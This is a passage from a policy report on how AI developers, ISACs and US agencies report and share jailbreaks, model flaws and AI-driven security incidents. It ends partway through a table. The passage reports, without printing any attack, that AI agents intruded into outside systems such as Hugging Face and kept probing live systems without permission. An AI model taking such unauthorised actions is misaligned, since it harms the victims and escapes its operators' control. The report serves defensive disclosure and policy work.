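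Fixing a model is also less certain than fixing an ordinary program. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model changes its behaviour on many inputs at once and may block the reported wording while a paraphrase still works. The developer can test many variants and report a success rate, as Anthropic did for the filter it added to Fable 5. But people may never all agree that the model is fixed, which would make it unclear when a promise to publish "once a patch exists" takes effect.

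Someone who finds a vulnerability may not know whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a jailbreak that affects several developers has to be reported to each of them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Even one company can have several channels. Google's reporting programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and directs the fourth elsewhere. Anthropic has a form specifically for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats (*Public Vulnerability Reporting*).

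A jailbreak often has no CVE number or equivalent identifier, so two developers could spend weeks on the same jailbreak without realising it, and a customer has no simple way to ask whether a supplier has dealt with it.

### The 2025 proposals and what became of them

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed three remedies in 2025. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) sets them out:

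- **A standard flaw report**, with rules of good faith for the finder, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
- **Legal and technical protection** for researchers who follow those rules, so that a developer does not sue them or ban their accounts.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center**, which would pass reports to all the affected developers and keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers had done about them.

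The standard report has made the most progress. In July 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could abuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The finder then has to fill in only six of up to 30 fields, whereas the forms in the survey had between 7 and 53. The tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the finder chooses who receives it. At its release, however, the tool was a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

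Researchers' legal protection still depends largely on each company's terms. Anthropic, for example, supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues were still calling for protection for good-faith researchers.

The coordination center does not exist in the form the 2025 paper proposed. FLARE-AI can take over some of the work of passing on reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* compares FLARE-AI to the platform CERT/CC uses for software flaws. But FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so it gives the public no record of whether developers fixed the reported problems.

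That was deliberate, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a flaw in a model's behaviour, and that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to the tool.

A further objection, suggested by the experience of open-source maintainers, is that if a finder can send one report to dozens of organisations, a false report will waste time at all of them. A coordinator that checks reports before passing them on, as CERT/CC does, would prevent much of this, but somebody would have to pay for the staff.

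Researchers and abusers may send a model the same prompts, so a company that offers researchers legal protection has to tell them apart. The good-faith rules help, because an abuser is unlikely to report the flaw promptly and in private. But no company can promise protection from criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even as evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI does not accept it and directs the finder to the proper authorities. With that exception, developers could promise in writing not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules, which would be a small burden and would not have to wait for a new institution.

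### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some of the internet's cryptography was weaker than experts had believed. Researchers at each company had discovered this independently while testing unreleased models. The flaw is in the mathematics, so no single vendor can fix it with a patch. Organisations have to replace the affected algorithms wherever they use them, which can take years.

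Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST chose for their resistance to future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and improved the security of their most capable models.

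The public had already received conflicting accounts of the findings. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly stated that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Anthropic had also recently published unrelated work on possible weaknesses in post-quantum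 algorithms, which added to the confusion.

The companies had good reasons to withhold their methods. Defenders can start replacing old cryptography without them, and attackers could use them immediately against anyone who had not finished replacing it. An early warning was still useful without the methods, because replacement is slow and other laboratories may make the same discovery.

Keeping the algorithms' names secret is harder to justify, because an organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know where to begin. Attackers who learned the names would know where to look, and capable AI models might need little more than that. But officials could tell the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids in confidence, using the sharing labels that security teams already have. Publicly ruling out particular fears would also help, although each one ruled out narrows an attacker's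 search.

Going to the US government first made sense because it can check the finding and protect its most sensitive networks. But the government also has a conflict of interest, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and may benefit if some weaknesses stay secret. Companies in other countries have to rely on the US government to warn them or their governments.

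The agencies and the two companies could have avoided the conflicting notices by agreeing on one description of the threat before anyone published. They could have released it on 2 December instead of leaving three days for rumours to spread.

The joint statement also gave no date for revealing more. The usual disclosure deadline of 45 or 90 days would be too short for a change to the internet's basic cryptography, but the companies could set a date for reviewing what to publish. In the meantime, they could publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws. Outsiders could later check that the published findings were the ones the companies held in December 2026.

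## Sharing with other frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely, so it was unusual for them to issue a joint public statement on cryptography. Frontier developers mostly exchange safety information in private. Their main formal channel is an agreement that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum.

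### The 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to create a trusted way of sharing information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and to set up legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler method, helping to notify researchers at the other members when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

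Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and the information has to fit one of three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model | Jailbreaks; adversarial inputs, which someone designs to make a model fail; data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in training data |
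| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission | Possible attackers, their methods, and technical signs of their activity |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; a model's ability to act on its own |

Capabilities of concern are probably the most commercially sensitive information to share. A company that warns its rivals that an unreleased model has become much better at hacking also reveals something about its next product.

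### Limits on use

The agreement tries to remove that worry by restricting what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of them for safety or security:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats, and compile indicators of compromise and profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Close known safety gaps in training, for example with artificially generated training data |
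| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that find and reduce risks, including simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
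| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at noticing odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

If a member warned the others that its unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid, a recipient could test its own models for the same ability. It could not use the warning to decide when to launch a competing product, or give it to sales staff to use against the other company.

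These limits are hard to enforce because an executive who has read the warning can't forget it when making product decisions. Some permitted uses also overlap with ordinary development. For example, a company can use a set of difficult biology questions to test for danger, but it could also train on them to make its model better at biology. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it mentions no audits or penalties in its public descriptions of the agreement. A recipient can reduce the risk by giving the material only to safety and security staff who have no say in product decisions.

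### How a jailbreak would get from one company to another

The biological jailbreak from the earlier example would qualify as a vulnerability. Suppose the finder's testers get it to work in 40 out of 50 attempts and send it to another member. The recipient's testers find that it also works on their own model. They train the model's filter on the jailbreak and many variations of it, retesting until the jailbreak stops working.

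The Forum has described only parts of this process:

| Step | What the Forum has described | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| The finder checks that the jailbreak qualifies | The agreement covers jailbreaks and concentrates on the most serious risks | How severe a jailbreak has to be, and who decides |
| The finder decides whether to share it | Sharing is voluntary | Any expected deadline, and how often members decline |
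| The finder sends it | The Forum has a secure, confidential system | Whether Forum staff check the material, and whether the finder can choose the recipients or stay anonymous |
| The recipient's staff receive it | The Forum brings together the teams that build technical solutions | How many people see it, and how soon |
| The recipient tests its own model | The agreement permits this use | Whether members have to test |
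| The recipient changes its safeguards | The agreement permits this use | Whether members have to fix a flaw, and how long they take |
| The recipient tells the finder the result | Only general statements that sharing has led to improvements | Whether this happens at all |

The last step matters because the finder needs to know when it can safely publish. If the jailbreak affects five other companies and one hasn't finished its repair, even a careful public account could help an attacker. The members could solve this by having each recipient send a short report on whether it is unaffected, working on a fix or finished.

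### Results from the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are questions that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum described the first year's results as promising and said sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

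The Forum did not say how many items the companies had exchanged, how quickly they arrived or how often a company had refused to share. It also gave no example of a safeguard that changed as a result. All six companies may therefore contribute regularly, or one or two may supply nearly everything.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a repaired jailbreak could help someone find a variation that still works. But publishing totals and typical response times would help attackers very little. Anthropic already publishes such totals for the software flaws its models find, even though many of them are unrepaired.

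### Plans to expand

In the same February update, the Forum said it would try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned more channels for sharing among industry, governments and others, and wanted to share safety tools too sensitive to publish. In May it was still "exploring" how to share with governments.

Public signs of progress are modest. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* named no new participants in late June 2026, and the Forum's *Publications* had listed no announcement of new ones by 10 September.

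Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law let them share. Meserole also wanted agencies to explain when information that companies volunteer might become public. Many developers already had voluntary links with the government, including with CAISI, and Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before building new ones. That would be quicker, but it would also favour the Forum, which runs one of those channels.

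The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came eight days after the hearing and applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. They concerned access to models, but a cautious lawyer might now hesitate to send details of a dangerous capability to a rival's international safety team.

### The Fable 5 dispute

The Fable 5 affair involved two Forum members, Amazon and Anthropic, and a jailbreak with possible uses in hacking, which is the kind of information the agreement covers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but its account does not mention the Forum. Amazon had other ways to reach Anthropic, as one of its largest investors and a partner in Project Glasswing.

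On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fable was offline by Friday night.

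Amazon therefore told Anthropic first, but Anthropic had very little time to respond before the government became involved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, thought the government's response was out of proportion to what the report contained.

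The agreement's nine permitted uses would not obviously have prevented any of this, because they restrict companies that receive information, and Amazon had found the jailbreak itself. It would be wrong to stop a company from telling the government about something it considers dangerous. But members could agree to give the developer and the government the same written report, and to tell the developer when they contact officials. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the one officials had relied on, but it apparently could not confirm this.

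#### A common severity scale

The dispute led to work on a shared way of rating jailbreaks. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic (2026) argued that developers needed a common standard to help them sort new findings and describe the risks consistently to governments and partners. Anthropic also published an early draft, on which it had been working with its Glasswing partners. The draft deals only with jailbreaks that help with hacking, and it asks four questions:

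- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone who knows the technique turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The answers produce a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is always level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be level 0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

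By that reasoning, Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's finding a very low score, because it maintained that other public models could do the same thing. Officials thought Mythos was more dangerous than anything else available and might have scored the finding much higher. Using the scale would not have settled the argument, but both sides could have focused on testing whether other models could find the same flaws.

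In November the Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how broad their scope is and how easy they are to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to the scale that security teams use for software flaws. Members could also use such a rating in their private channel, so that a company that receives twenty new jailbreaks knows which to test first. However, the finder's score should be provisional, because a company may be tempted to exaggerate a rival's flaw or play down its own.

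### The Hugging Face intrusion

There is no public evidence that the Forum helped with the July intrusion either. Its publications list had nothing about the intrusion by 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI took responsibility. Members may have exchanged warnings privately, but Anthropic began searching its own tests because of OpenAI's public announcement.

If OpenAI had told the other members about the warning signs its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have searched its records in June and found the January and April incidents a month or two sooner. But a company can share a warning only after someone inside it has recognised the problem, and OpenAI's leaders had not.

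Hugging Face could not have used the channel because it was not a member. The Forum could still have helped it identify the intruder by asking all six companies whether the server or account belonged to them. OpenAI could have confirmed that the server was its own, and the other five could have ruled themselves out. The Forum has not described any such service for outsiders, although it would need few resources and would not require anyone to share a jailbreak or trade secret.

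### Cooperation against distillation

The most specific report of companies using the Forum concerns distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The Forum had published a brief on distillation in February.

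Someone who wants to copy a model can use many accounts and move to another provider when one blocks them, so each company may see only part of the operation. Companies can recognise it sooner if they compare the technical signs each has found.

Meserole presents distillation as a security problem because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. That is a serious concern, but the three companies would also like to stop competitors from producing cheaper versions of their products. The agreement permits uses "for safety and security purposes only", but the safety and commercial purposes are hard to separate here.

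Comparing signs of abuse seems compatible with the agreement, but antitrust law still limits what the companies may do together. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests that the members' lawyers are unsure where those limits are.

### Who belongs in the group

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a company that wants to join must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. The report lists a board of six people, one from each member company, so applicants would presumably need the approval of companies they compete with.

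The argument for a small group is strongest when the information is dangerous, because each additional recipient could leak a working jailbreak. Six companies can get to know one another's safety teams, and all of them have the staff to test a finding and repair a model. The Forum also argues that a narrow scope keeps important warnings from getting lost among minor ones. A small group should also be faster, but the Forum has published nothing showing whether it is.

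Membership of the Forum doesn't guarantee trust, as the Fable 5 affair showed, or strong safeguards. FAR.AI, the safety group that Gleave leads, tested four models in July 2026 and found that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on the models from Google, a Forum member, and SpaceXAI, a non-member, failed (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

#### Other Western and smaller developers

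SpaceXAI is one obvious candidate for wider sharing, because someone the Forum's six members have blocked can use Grok instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies for handling severe risks from their models. Half of them were outside the Forum: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI, now SpaceXAI. The Forum could reasonably choose participants for its pilot from this list, although a published policy doesn't prove that a company is careful.

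Leaving these companies out also gives the members an advantage. If the six largest developers pool their knowledge of attacks, their models become safer than smaller rivals' models, because those rivals have fewer people to find the same flaws. The members paid for that knowledge and may feel entitled to it, but people harmed by a smaller company's model do not benefit from the arrangement.

#### Chinese and open-weight developers

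Chinese developers are harder to include. The members are trying to detect Chinese companies that copy their models, so they are unlikely to send those companies details of unfixed weaknesses, and export controls might forbid it. Yet the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable in tests Anthropic ran after the Amazon report, so restricting American models only partly limits access to these capabilities.

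Members could instead send a warning after they have repaired their own models. They could describe the kind of dangerous request that gets through and how to test for it, without including the models' answers. Waiting would leave Chinese users exposed for longer, and a recipient might ignore the warning or misuse it. For an open-weight model, the warning could improve only the next version. Even so, sending it seems better than telling these developers nothing.

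#### Outside researchers and companies under attack

Outside researchers find many of the flaws that the Forum's members would want to hear about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers and knows people at others, gets mixed results when it reports flaws. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. The Forum has not said whether its members pass such findings on to one another. It could accept reports from a few trusted testing groups without giving them access to everything else its members share.

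The companies that get attacked mostly need different information. Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog needed to know which accounts, servers or software flaws were involved, and had no use for a collection of biological jailbreaks. Admitting every potential victim to the Forum would make the group too large to handle its most dangerous material.

The Forum's members could share working jailbreaks and details of unreleased models only with each other, and send less dangerous warnings to a wider group. The Forum's planned pilot could test this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority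 for Frontier AI*, it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them. With similar powers, the new authority could require its members to pass on urgent warnings, including to companies that don't belong to it.

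## Using industry security groups and the US cyber agency

Most organisations an AI agent might attack can't join the Frontier Model Forum, but many hospitals, banks and city governments already belong to an ISAC. An AI developer can warn all of an ISAC's members through one office. In the United States, it can also contact CISA, the federal cyber agency, which works with every industry.

### How a warning travels through an ISAC

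Suppose again that a customer has used a jailbroken model to look for weak points in a hospital group's network. The developer has closed the account and called the hospital group, but it doesn't know which other hospitals the customer has probed. It could send a warning to Health-ISAC, which serves the health industry. ISACs have different rules, but the warning would typically go through the same few stages.

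The developer submits the network addresses the customer used, the times, and a short account of what the customer was trying to find, but leaves out the jailbreak. It adds a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label and says whether members may know who sent the warning.

The ISAC's staff then remove the names of the developer and the hospital group, along with any details that would identify them. The developer's identity is harder to hide than the hospital group's because there are thousands of hospitals but only a few frontier developers. A single phrase about how the model behaved could identify the company.

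Next, analysts compare the warning with what other members have reported. If two hospitals saw the same address last week, the activity starts to look like a coordinated campaign. The analysts also check whether blocking an address would harm others, since it may belong to a cloud company with thousands of innocent customers.

The ISAC sends the finished alert to its members, and to other ISACs if their industries could be targeted next. IT-ISAC says such exchanges happen regularly through the National Council of ISACs. Members search their logs, block the addresses and, ideally, tell the ISAC what they found so that it can update the alert.

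The last stage depends on how useful the alert is. John Denning of FS-ISAC, the financial industry's security group, said at a conference panel that the value of trust comes from "converting trust into action" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). His group therefore concentrates on advice that members can carry out. For a small clinic with one IT employee, an instruction such as "search for connections to this address since Monday" is much more useful than a long analysis of the attacker.

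Removing names can also discourage other members from sharing. Denise Anderson, who leads Health-ISAC, told the same panel that this happened in FS-ISAC's early days, when banks were reluctant to put their names on what they shared. Once members could see who was contributing, they contributed more. A developer could ask for anonymity while it is still investigating and let the ISAC name it later.

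ISACs are also considering how much of this work to give to AI. Health-ISAC is looking into using it to send alerts faster. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality industry's ISAC worries that AI analysis could break the "chain of custody" of the data, leaving members unsure where a claim came from. A false alert blaming an AI company would be especially awkward.

### What rival developers cannot provide

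A developer can see what a customer asked its model, but usually not what the customer did with the answers. The victim of an intrusion sees the attack but may not know that an AI model was involved. An ISAC can combine information from both, which a rival developer can't do because it has the same limited view as the first.

An ISAC also reaches organisations that the developer has never dealt with. The developer in the example may have no security contacts at any other hospital. Health-ISAC has those contacts, and its members are more likely to act on an alert from a group they know than on an unexpected email from an AI company.

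Members sometimes also provide practical help. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers were flooding large US banks' websites with traffic and hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with one of their targets. According to Anderson, members of FS-ISAC sent staff to help the small bank restart operations. An AI developer whose agents have damaged a small company could use similar help, since the victim may not want the developer's engineers on its servers.

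OpenAI has begun working with one of these groups, the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a programme in which participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five full-time security staff, and federal support for their ISAC has changed, so the help is probably welcome. But the pilot is about defence in general, and SC Media doesn't mention any arrangement for OpenAI to warn the ISAC's members when an OpenAI model causes trouble.

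### CISA's playbook

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, covers that kind of warning. CISA wrote it for companies that provide, develop or use AI. It is mainly for partners in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, but anyone can email a report. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries contributed through two CISA exercises.

Reporting is voluntary and has no deadline. CISA asks partners to share "early and often" and accepts incomplete reports. Its checklist has nine parts:

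| Part of the report | What CISA would like to know |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempt or a vulnerability; whether the sender learned of it first-hand; how sure the sender is |
| Detection | How the attacker got in, how the sender noticed, and any indicators of compromise, with times |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are using, and others that the sender considers critical |
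| Affected AI | The model's name, version, developer and training data; any agents or outside platforms connected to it |
| Victims | Who or which industry the attack affected, how many users, how serious the harm was, and which outside systems the model could reach |
| Wider effects | How far the attacker spread, what the attacker took, and any effect on suppliers, critical infrastructure or the government |
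| Repairs | What the sender has done, such as going back to an earlier version of the model |
| Attacker | Any suspect, the attacker's methods, and how confident the sender is |
| Technical evidence | Prompts and answers that show how the attack worked, and whether the method is new |

The questions about confidence are particularly useful because they let a company report a suspicion on the first day, and label it as one, instead of waiting for proof.

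CISA checks the report, removes identifying details and adds what it knows from other sources. It may then warn potential victims, publish advice on detecting the attack, or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers. It can pass the material to companies, other agencies and foreign partners, but only as far as the TLP label allows. The 2015 information-sharing law protects the sender if the material meets the law's definitions.

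A report to CISA might have helped in the July intrusion. Hugging Face had found the name of a server involved in the attack, and CISA's list of actions includes identifying and notifying victims. If CISA had asked the server's owner whether someone had hijacked the server, the question would have gone to OpenAI. CISA would have had to respond quickly, because the two companies made the connection themselves within about a week.

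The playbook's checklist is better suited to reporting attacks on AI systems than attacks carried out by them. Its section on attackers is written for cases involving a person or group with a motive, and doesn't cover whether the developer has stopped the model or kept its records. A company reporting a runaway agent would have to add that information. The playbook also doesn't cover jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

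### CISA's capacity in late 2026

CISA has lost many of the people who would handle these reports. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, described the agency as "in tatters" in a discussion of a June 2026 executive order. The Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. CISA was trying to hire again in February.

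Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who works at the Cyber Threat Alliance, said CISA would normally help policymakers understand new threats but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) also reported that Jen Easterly, CISA's director when the playbook came out, wanted the government to empower the agency to work with frontier AI companies.

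The administration has since given part of that role to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

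In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. CISA already invites such reports in its playbook. If the task force creates a second reporting route, companies will need to know which one to use.

CISA still works on AI. In October, it and the NSA led work on new voluntary guidance for frontier developers on keeping models inside their test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. CISA also helps run a new clearinghouse for software flaws.

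These activities show that CISA still has some AI staff, but not how quickly one of them would read a report sent under the playbook, or how many companies send such reports. A developer can find out more by emailing the playbook's contact address before an incident and seeing who answers. During an incident, relying on CISA alone to warn the victims would be unwise.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026 under the June executive order. It handles the large number of software flaws that AI models are finding. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon.

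Gold Eagle's staff receive reports, check that the flaws are real, remove duplicates and decide which to fix first. They also try to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. Engineers from government and industry then work on the repairs, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a way to send details of unpatched flaws to companies without leaking them. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House did not say which AI developers were taking part.

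Gold Eagle is the wrong place to report an intrusion, although some headlines describe it as a channel for AI threats. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels, and ordinary vulnerabilities through CISA's disclosure platform. OpenAI could have used Gold Eagle to report the flaws its agents found in JFrog's product, but not the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

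Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act, which Congress has repeatedly extended for short periods. A senior official told The Record that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley suggests that participants could sign contracts that provide some of the same protections. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it could not stop an outsider from suing.

### The AI-ISAC

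In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of an industry.

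By 3 February 2026 the plan was a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, said the memo was circulating among agencies and contained several options. The government had not decided how to divide leadership between officials and industry. Andersen told reporters, including Nextgov's, that he wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. He also worried that a poorly designed center would lead companies to create a parallel group.

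The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened. In March, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described it as something the plan called for. Meanwhile, the administration launched Gold Eagle and the task force, which each do part of the center's intended work. Andersen's worry also proved reasonable, because in July more than twenty companies formed an alliance that soon proposed its own exchange.

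#### The private AI-ISAC

A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. It launched in October 2025 within the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a body for information-sharing groups that don't have to be tied to one industry. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) promises round-the-clock security intelligence and describes the group as a "globally trusted platform", but it names no AI developer as a member.

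Two former Homeland Security officials spoke at the launch event, which could add to the confusion with the government's planned center. A company that receives an invitation from "the AI-ISAC" should check which organisation sent it, who the members are and who would see its reports.

### A new center or the existing ones

IT-ISAC argues that the government's center is unnecessary. It sees AI as one of many tools attackers use, and points out that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or malicious software. An ISAC should assess all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. If the government has information about such threats, it can share it with the existing ISACs today.

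This argument is convincing when a criminal uses a model to attack a bank. The bank needs to know how to recognise the attack, and FS-ISAC knows what banks' systems look like. An AI-ISAC would probably have to send its warning through FS-ISAC anyway.

The argument is weaker when the AI system itself goes wrong. No criminal was using OpenAI's agents, and the most useful lessons for other developers concerned test environments and monitoring. An analyst who spends most days on ransomware may not know what to look for in an agent's transcript. AI developers also lack their own ISAC, though Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's risk management center, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure.

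In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center", which would go further than an ISAC. CNAS bases its argument for sharing on an attack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring, since the government might otherwise never have heard of it.

A sensible first step would be a group for AI developers within IT-ISAC. The group could use IT-ISAC's staff and links to other industries, and hire a few people who understand how models fail. If developers refused to join, or the analysts could not handle the reports, the government would have a better reason to build something new. IT-ISAC would gain members and influence from this, but the group could also start much sooner than a center that has been in planning for over a year.

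### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The July intrusion prompted the industry's own proposal. On 27 July, about two dozen companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open tools for AI security. By 4 August it had more than 120 members and had published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report what their AI agents had done wrong. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

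Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- got into or exploited someone else's system without permission;
- exposed confidential information;
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

Members would also report some near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, a rule that would have covered Anthropic's incidents. They would keep the agent's prompts, its records of each action, and the permissions and credentials it had used. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that government agencies could take part as observers with no control.

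SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur at several companies. They could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that any company could use. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings.

#### The deadlines, applied to July

The draft sets deadlines for each stage. The table applies them to the two best-known cases, counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face and the day Anthropic found its incidents.

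| SAFE's draft deadline | OpenAI, from 20 July | Anthropic, from 24 July |
|---|---|---|
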